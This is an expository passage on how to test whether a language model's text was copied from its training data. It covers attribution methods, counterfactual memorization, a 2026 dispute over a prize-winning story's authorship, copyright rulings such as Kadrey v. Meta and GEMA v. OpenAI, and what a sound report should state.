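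These rankings compare two estimates, and either could be wrong. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on facts whose sources were known. They trained a model further on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up computer function, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it. An influence-based method called TRAK ranked about 90% of the true sources at the top when each fact had one document, but below 10% when each had fifty. EK-FAC, which Anders and colleagues relied on, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and their sources.

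Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the usual methods average their scores with those of all the other tokens. Recall of the true sources rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when the researchers counted only the highest-scoring tokens and changed the error measure used to compute the gradients. The same averaging could affect the score of a novel that contributed one sentence, because the rest of the book would dilute that sentence's score.

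*DATE-LM* (2025), another benchmark, altered the facts in its training examples so that shared wording was no longer a reliable clue. Influence-based methods then beat BM25, which matches words. Earlier tests had favoured word matching because the sources shared words with the answers. This suggests that word matching is better for finding the source of a copied sentence, while influence estimates could be more useful for a reworded one. Neither study tested fiction.

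#### Checking the estimates by retraining

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by training small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

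The results depended on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same construction. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the figure was only 30% with the best method, though many of the other sentences were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts linking two names, such as Paris and France, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences contained both names, and 66% contained just one.

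Removing the obvious sources from the training data often made little difference. A model trained on Wikipedia answered 20.5% of the questions about facts that its data supported. Without the supporting sentences, it still answered 17.3%, perhaps partly because related sentences provided enough information. A sentence in a story can also have scattered origins, so it is risky to assume that the closest match caused it.

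Copies cause trouble here too, because if ten pages contain the lamp sentence, each may appear to have no influence even though the model learned it from the ten together. Influence functions also assume that training has reached a point where no small change to the model would reduce its errors further, which is rarely true of language models.

### Training with and without the source

The strongest test is to train models with and without a document and compare them. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the *counterfactual memorization* of a training document x as:

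mem(x) = (average of M(f, x) over models f trained with x) − (average of M(f, x) over models f trained without x)

M(f, x) is the share of tokens in document x that model f predicts correctly from the text before each one. If models trained with the 1998 story predict 70% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 45%, the story's counterfactual memorization is 0.25. The 45% is the share that models can predict from general knowledge of English and of lighthouse stories.

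One pair of models isn't enough, because random differences between training runs can hide the effect of a single document. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections of about two million documents. They trained each model on a random quarter of the documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. They could therefore use the same 400 models to score every document in a collection.

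| Training document | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|
| Press notice in capital letters | 0.65 |
| Soup recipe | 0.58 |
| News report about a suspended student | 0.28 |
| Stock-options notice written from a template | 0.04 |

Unusual text scored highest, while text with many near-copies scored low. The stock-options notice is easy to predict, but it scored low because models trained without it were still trained on others almost like it. Among documents with near-copies, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). A famous line would therefore score low even if every model could reproduce it.

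Zhang and colleagues extend the definition to the effect of one text on another:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = (average of M(f, x′) over models f trained with x) − (average of M(f, x′) over models f trained without x)

The influence of x on x′ comes close to testing derivation if x is the 1998 story and x′ is the model's story, but it measures how well models predict the generated story, not whether they would write it. For news articles, the influence was 0.38 when the two texts were almost identical and 0.07 when they were slightly different reports of the same ice hockey match. Pairs with an influence below 0.02 had no noticeable connection.

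The researchers also measured the influence of training documents on 24,576 articles generated by an older model, Grover. The highest values were about half those for real articles. This may understate the effect, because Grover was trained on the whole news collection and the study covered only its first two million documents. The study's models had about 112 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Strong influence usually came with a large overlap in wording, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models could also show it between texts that share only their meaning.

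When a large model has been trained only once, nobody can observe how it would have behaved without a particular text. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates the average effect of groups of texts that the model saw at the same point in training, because the effect of a single text is difficult to estimate. This average can show how much a model tends to memorize, but it doesn't settle a dispute about one story.

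Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, experimented with larger models, of up to eight billion parameters. They inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, along with other texts, into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random for each passage. They also trained matching models without the insertions.

How much a passage affected a model depended on the rest of the training. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. So proving that the 1998 story was in the training data wouldn't show that it had any lasting effect.

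The choice of measure also affected the result. One of the larger models gave a Wikipedia passage a detectably higher probability when its training data contained four copies, but its ability to continue the passage word for word showed no significant difference until there were 16. A source can therefore change a model's probabilities without making it measurably more likely to copy.

### Tests open to outsiders

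The stronger tests need access that most developers don't give.

| Test | What it needs | Possible for an outsider studying a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web and books for the phrase | Public search indexes | Yes |
| Comparing text from before and after the cutoff | Access to the model and its cutoff date | Yes |
| Searching the real training data | The full training data | No |
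| Estimating influence | The training data and the model's weights | No |
| Training with and without the source | The training data, the training software and a great deal of computing power | No |

OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a developer could use it to search its own data with relatively little computation. Estimating influence takes far more. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors for one prompt and 100,000 documents. They suggest using word matching to choose candidates and estimating the influence of only those. This saves time but would miss influential documents with different wording.

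Closed models can hold long passages of books that they do not normally output, so outsiders can't conclude from ordinary output that a book was absent from the training data. An outsider can instead train copies of an open model further, with and without the suspected source. If only the copy trained on the source writes the lamp sentence, that shows that training on the source can cause a model to write it, but not that it did so in the closed model.

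## Interpreting a result: originality, authorship and copyright

In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* published "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Within a week, readers were accusing Nazir of using AI. A researcher then published a phrase search that seemed to trace parts of the story to fan fiction. The researcher took the matches as signs that the writing was unoriginal, machine-made and a kind of plagiarism. Matching phrases support each of these three claims to a different degree.

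### The phrase search on "The Serpent in the Grove"

The accusation began when Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the story through the AI detector Pangram, which rated all of it as machine-written, according to Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI*. Nazir says he wrote it himself. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* reports his explanation that he dictates his work because health conditions keep him from typing for long. After the review of drafts and notes that Farook described, the organisers named him the overall winner on 30 June, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). People still disagree about who wrote the story, and *Granta* has stopped publishing the prize's stories.

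In *AI-slop, GrantaGate and Bad Writing*, Tuhin Chakrabarty describes asking a student to run the phrase search on the story with infini-gram, then lists phrases alongside web pages from which a model might have taken them.

| Phrase in the story | Possible source | Longest shared passage |
|---|---|---|
| "woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa" | Fan fiction: "She smelled cooking and the sour tang of fermenting grain" | 6 words |
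| "His eyes narrowed against the glare outside" | Horror blog: "His eyes narrowed against the glare of the halogen strip lights" | 6 words |
| "with the patience of a reptile" | *The Mangled Spider*: "She has the patience of a reptile" | 5 words |
| "Something coiled inside her chest" | Fan fiction: "Something coiled inside her stomach" | 4 words |
| "as if the earth swallows a shout" | Fan fiction: "He swallows a shout of pain" | 3 words |

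Chakrabarty argued that these matches show how language models "stitch together verbatim expressions from different sources", but the post presents each source only as a possibility and concedes that nobody can look inside a model to check.

One commenter wrote that none of the examples was especially rare and suggested running the same search on something written in 2020. Another disputed Chakrabarty's link between "the air sweet with cane and forgetting" and a television review about an elderly relative who needs a walking cane, saying that the phrase refers to sugarcane. That is almost certainly right, because the line describes the inside of a rum shop and rum is made from sugarcane. An exact search can't tell the two meanings apart.

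The first objection matters more, because it applies to every phrase on the list. The longest match in the table is six words, and ordinary human writing typically has matches of about that length in a large corpus. For a web-sized corpus and a story as long as Nazir's (3,385 words), the simple chance formula gives a longest match of about eight words. A search of almost any human story that long should therefore find passages like these. Chakrabarty's online demo also showed matches of 10 and 11 tokens. The same reader found most of those familiar too, but nobody seems to have checked how often human stories contain them.

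The obvious controls were earlier winners of the same prize. Five regional winners a year from 2012 to 2022 would give about 55 similar stories from before ChatGPT, often from the same parts of the world. *Granta* published them, so an investigator would first have to remove copies of each story from the corpus. The phrases in the table were selected from thousands, so the same person would then have to pick the most suspicious phrases from every story without knowing which was Nazir's. With 55 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/56, or about 1.8%.

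The search also needed a positive control, such as 50 stories that a language model wrote from a summary of Nazir's plot. If those stories contained no more of these fragments than the old prize-winners did, finding fragments in "The Serpent in the Grove" would not be evidence that a model wrote it.

Chakrabarty also treats phrases that seem to come from nowhere, such as "the girl smiled like sunrise over a sink", as typical of AI. If both familiar and unfamiliar phrases are evidence of AI, no result of the search could count in the writer's favour.

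In July, Ai2 more cautiously described the match for "sour tang of fermenting" as evidence that the expression appeared elsewhere, and quoted Chakrabarty calling such matches "circumstantial evidence that supports an AI detector score". This claim is much weaker than the claim of stitching, and is reasonable if machine-written stories contain more such phrases than comparable human stories do.

### Originality

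A low overlap score is often taken as a sign of creativity. Saakyan and colleagues tested that assumption on the *New Yorker* and language-model passages described earlier. They split each passage into short expressions at the punctuation marks and highlighted about half of them. Three professional writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and was unusual or surprising. An expression counted as creative only if the writer said yes to all three. Including a smaller follow-up on two newer models, the study collected 8,618 ratings of 2,783 expressions.

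The researchers measured novelty by how surprising each expression was, given the model's training data. For each word, a program finds the longest run of words just before it that occurs in the data, then checks how often that word follows the run there. If "the sour tang of" occurred 200 times and "fermenting" came next four times, "fermenting" would get a probability of 2%. Expressions full of improbable words get high novelty scores.

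In the quarter of expressions with the highest novelty scores, 91% of the ratings were not "creative". For 79% of these expressions, no rater chose "creative". The 91% figure partly reflects how rarely the writers marked any expression as unusual or surprising, which they did for only 7% of all expressions. Most phrases in any story are plain, including most of the rare ones. Novelty did help to predict the ratings, as the odds that a writer judged an expression creative rose by a factor of 1.96 with each standard deviation of novelty.

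About a quarter of the expressions that a writer judged creative had below-average novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses common words in a common order and gets its effect from its context.

In the text by Ai2's models, the more novel an expression was, the less likely the writers were to say that it fitted its context. The human passages showed no such pattern. GPT-5's phrase "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", describing how someone prays, scored very high for novelty, but a writer judged that it didn't fit. A model can therefore get a low overlap score by writing oddly.

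The study also tested the Creativity Index on pairs of passages imitating famous authors. Experts tended to prefer the passage with the higher index (odds ratio 1.66, p = 0.038), whereas Tutone and colleagues found almost no relation between the index and ordinary readers' ratings. One possible reason is that each pair the experts judged contained one passage by a trained writer and one by a machine. Human passages tend to score higher on the index, so if the experts mostly preferred them, the index would predict their choices even if it didn't measure the qualities they liked.

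If a story has higher coverage than the controls, a critic can reasonably argue that its wording is familiar. Judging whether the story is creative still requires reading it.

### Authorship

Overlap is weak circumstantial evidence of who wrote a text. The averages in the Amazon book study imply that, if scores follow bell curves, a cutoff that catches half of the AI-heavy bestsellers would also flag about 22% of the human-written ones. An AI-heavy book is then about 2.3 times as likely as a human-written one to score above the cutoff. For a single book, such a score would raise an initial 50% estimate of the chance of AI use to about 69%, and a 10% estimate to about 20%.

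False alarms will be most common among writers who follow a formula. The human-written bestsellers in the study had about twice as much rare-phrase overlap as the award-winning fiction, so a cutoff based on the award-winning fiction would flag many human romance writers. Literary fiction has formulas too. Global Voices quotes the critic Lina Abushouk, who argues that the conventions of "authentic" postcolonial prose are so settled that a language model can reproduce them convincingly. If she is right, a Caribbean writer who follows those conventions will resemble a model, and a human control from another tradition wouldn't reveal the problem. The same article quotes James O'Sullivan, who warns that public accusations will harm writers whose style resembles machine prose for reasons unrelated to AI.

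Detectors face the same objection. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls them unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. But the detector test had the kind of control that the phrase search lacked. Kejera reports that someone ran Pangram on every winning story since 2012 and it flagged at least some AI use in stories by three writers, including Nazir.

Five winners a year since 2012 make about 75 stories. At the 0.04% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier, random error would produce about 0.03 false alarms among them, so the three flags are unlikely to be chance. A general bias against Commonwealth English should also have led the detector to flag many of the other 72 or so. The detector could still be misreading a lyrical style that only a few winners use. The organisers' review of drafts conflicts with Pangram's result, and a list of shared phrases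 can't show which is right.

The Caine Prize for African writing had a similar dispute later in the year. Its organisers confirmed Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as the 2026 winner after a review found "no evidence" of generative AI use, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026). NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias. Drafts, notes and a conversation with the writer are direct evidence of who wrote a story, unlike phrase matches, which can arise when a person or a model picks up a phrase from fan fiction or invents it independently.

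Authorship and originality are also separate questions. In Saakyan and colleagues' study, Pangram correctly identified every machine-written passage, but its scores didn't predict which expressions the professional writers would find creative.

### Copyright

In American law, someone who sues over copying generally has to show that the defendant copied the work and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. Two authors who independently write the same sentence don't infringe each other's copyright. Overlap scores, control pairs and tests of derivation help show whether copying occurred. Substantial similarity depends on which words the defendant took and how much they matter to the original, so no percentage can settle it.

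In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled against the magazine *The Nation* for printing about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of about 200,000 words. It did so largely because the magazine had taken the heart of the book. The quotations made up about 0.15% of the memoir but at least 13% of the article. A test that reported only the share of the memoir would have made the copying look trivial.

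Copyright doesn't protect facts, ideas or a general style, and it rarely protects a phrase as short as "the sour tang of fermenting". Chakrabarty noted that some people would say such borrowing isn't technically infringement because the expressions are so short. But copyright can protect a detailed plot or a distinctive character, so a story with no matching phrases may still infringe.

#### Thresholds borrowed from law

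Researchers sometimes use a number from law to decide which matches count. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that measures copyright compliance with a "160-character legal threshold", or roughly 22 to 32 words. The number comes from a German law that protects uploads with short quotations from automatic blocking by online platforms. It doesn't determine whether copying a passage is legal.

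In a 2009 case about newspaper articles, the EU's highest court held that an extract of eleven words can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. A benchmark can still use the much longer cutoff of 160 characters for convenience, but its results are counts of long matches, not of infringements.

#### Kadrey v. Meta

In this American case, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* explains that Judge Vince Chhabria had already rejected their claim that every Llama output infringes their copyright, because they hadn't identified any specific infringing output.

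In June 2025, Judge Chhabria ruled that Meta's training was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without permission. Neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than "50 words and punctuation marks" from any of the authors' books, according to Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Because that count includes punctuation, the longest passages may have had noticeably fewer than fifty words. Chhabria also rejected an argument based on imitation, because style isn't copyrightable, as the law firm Finnegan notes.

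The fifty-word figure is what two experts obtained from particular models, not a legal limit. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Chhabria suggested that companies would generally have to pay for the books they train on, but wrote that courts "must decide cases based on the evidence presented by the parties".

Different evidence might have looked worse for Meta. Liu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced little of the books they tested, while the version without instruction tuning reproduced much more. After fine-tuning, models from other companies reproduced single passages of more than 460 words. Liu and colleagues argue that such results undermine rulings that rely on companies' safeguards against copying.

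#### GEMA v. OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court reached a different result five months later, after the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), explains unusually clearly how the judges inferred memorization.

GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were. In some tests they used a custom version of the chatbot with instructions that it knew all song lyrics. OpenAI responded by giving the chatbot a list of thirteen small tasks, including one asking for the German word for an electrical device that moves air with blades. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. This worked like a control, since it showed that prompting can produce lyrics piece by piece.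 The judges accepted that, but found that GEMA's simple questions were not comparable.

They also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They used no control pairs, but the arithmetic supports their conclusion. The reproduced passages ranged from about 15 words to just over 70, according to *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the legal scholar's blog TechnoLlama. For an answer and a song of 300 words each, the chance of a 15-word match is at most about one in ten billion, even if each extra word makes a chance match only ten times rarer. The other usual explanations were also weak, because the lyrics were in the training data and web search was off.

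The court then held that storing the lyrics in the model was itself a reproduction. It was enough that the model could generate recognisable versions of them, even though the lyrics it had produced contained changes. An exact-match score would therefore understate what the judges counted as copying. The 160-character threshold would too, since fifteen German words take up only about 100 characters. TechnoLlama criticises the ruling for treating such short passages as substantial but agrees that the test is qualitative. OpenAI's case is now pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

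The same court ruled against the AI music company Suno in July 2026. Its order covers altered versions of five musical works and of the refrain of a sixth (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). The court again treated changed copies as infringing, but because the case concerns music, it gives little guidance on how much wording one story may share with another.

#### How often, and under what conditions

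The next important American ruling may depend on how often copying happens. In October 2026, OpenAI told a New York court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI also says that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. The sample includes conversations about recipes and homework, so the rate doesn't show how often someone who asks about a news article gets a copy of it.

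In a brief to the same court, the law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argues that whether a use is transformative depends on a model's outputs under realistic conditions (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). By that standard, a hundred attempts per excerpt from a fine-tuned model would count for little. Liu and colleagues would answer that expanding a plot summary into prose is a normal job for a writing assistant. The two sides disagree partly because Sag considers what users usually receive, while Liu and colleagues measure what the model contains. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers, who say the case covers 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling in early November.

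### What a sound report states

Many of these disputes would be easier to judge if the people who ran the tests had reported the same few things.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Its name, size and date, whether it is the model's real training data, and how the investigator removed copies of the tested text |
| Measure | The formula and denominator, any changes to the texts, and the treatment of wording from the prompt |
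| Threshold | The minimum match length, and whether the investigator chose it before seeing any scores |
| Controls | Their number, genre, length and period, with the full range of their scores |
| Candidates | Who suggested the source and when, how many texts the search covered, and how many generated texts the investigator looked at |
| Power | The share of known borrowings that the test found, for each kind of borrowing |
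| Claim | What the evidence supports, and which other explanations remain |

The two paragraphs below use invented figures. The first reports a positive result:

A reader named the 1998 story before anyone compared the texts. The generated story and the 1998 story share a twelve-word passage, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The prompt contains no part of the passage, and web search was off. The controls are 20 human-written sea stories from the 1990s, each 800 to 1,200 words long. None of their 190 pairs shares more than nine consecutive words, so the p-value is 1/191, or 0.5%, though this is approximate because the pairs come from only 20 stories. The passage doesn't occur in RedPajama (1.4 trillion tokens) outside copies of the 1998 story. With a minimum match of ten words, chosen in advance, the test detected 48 of 50 stories with a copied sentence but only 6 of 50 paraphrased retellings.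 The evidence supports the claim that this passage came from the 1998 story or from a text quoting it. The developer keeps its training data private, so we can't confirm that the model trained on the story. The result doesn't show that the rest of the generated story is borrowed or that a court would find infringement.

The second reports a null result:

Nobody had suggested a source, so we compared the generated story with 1,000 sea stories published between 1950 and 2020. Its longest match is nine words. We ran the same search on 99 human-written sea stories of similar length, and 71 of them have a match at least that long (p = 0.72). Only four have a match of sixteen words or more, so we would have treated a match of that length as unusual. To measure the search's power, we inserted a 20-word sentence from one of the 1,000 stories into each of 50 other stories, and the search found 47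 of them. It found only 4 of 50 paraphrased retellings. The result is good evidence that the generated story doesn't copy a long sentence from any of the 1,000 stories. It is weak evidence against paraphrase or a borrowed plot, and we did not search outside the collection, so we do not claim that the story is original.
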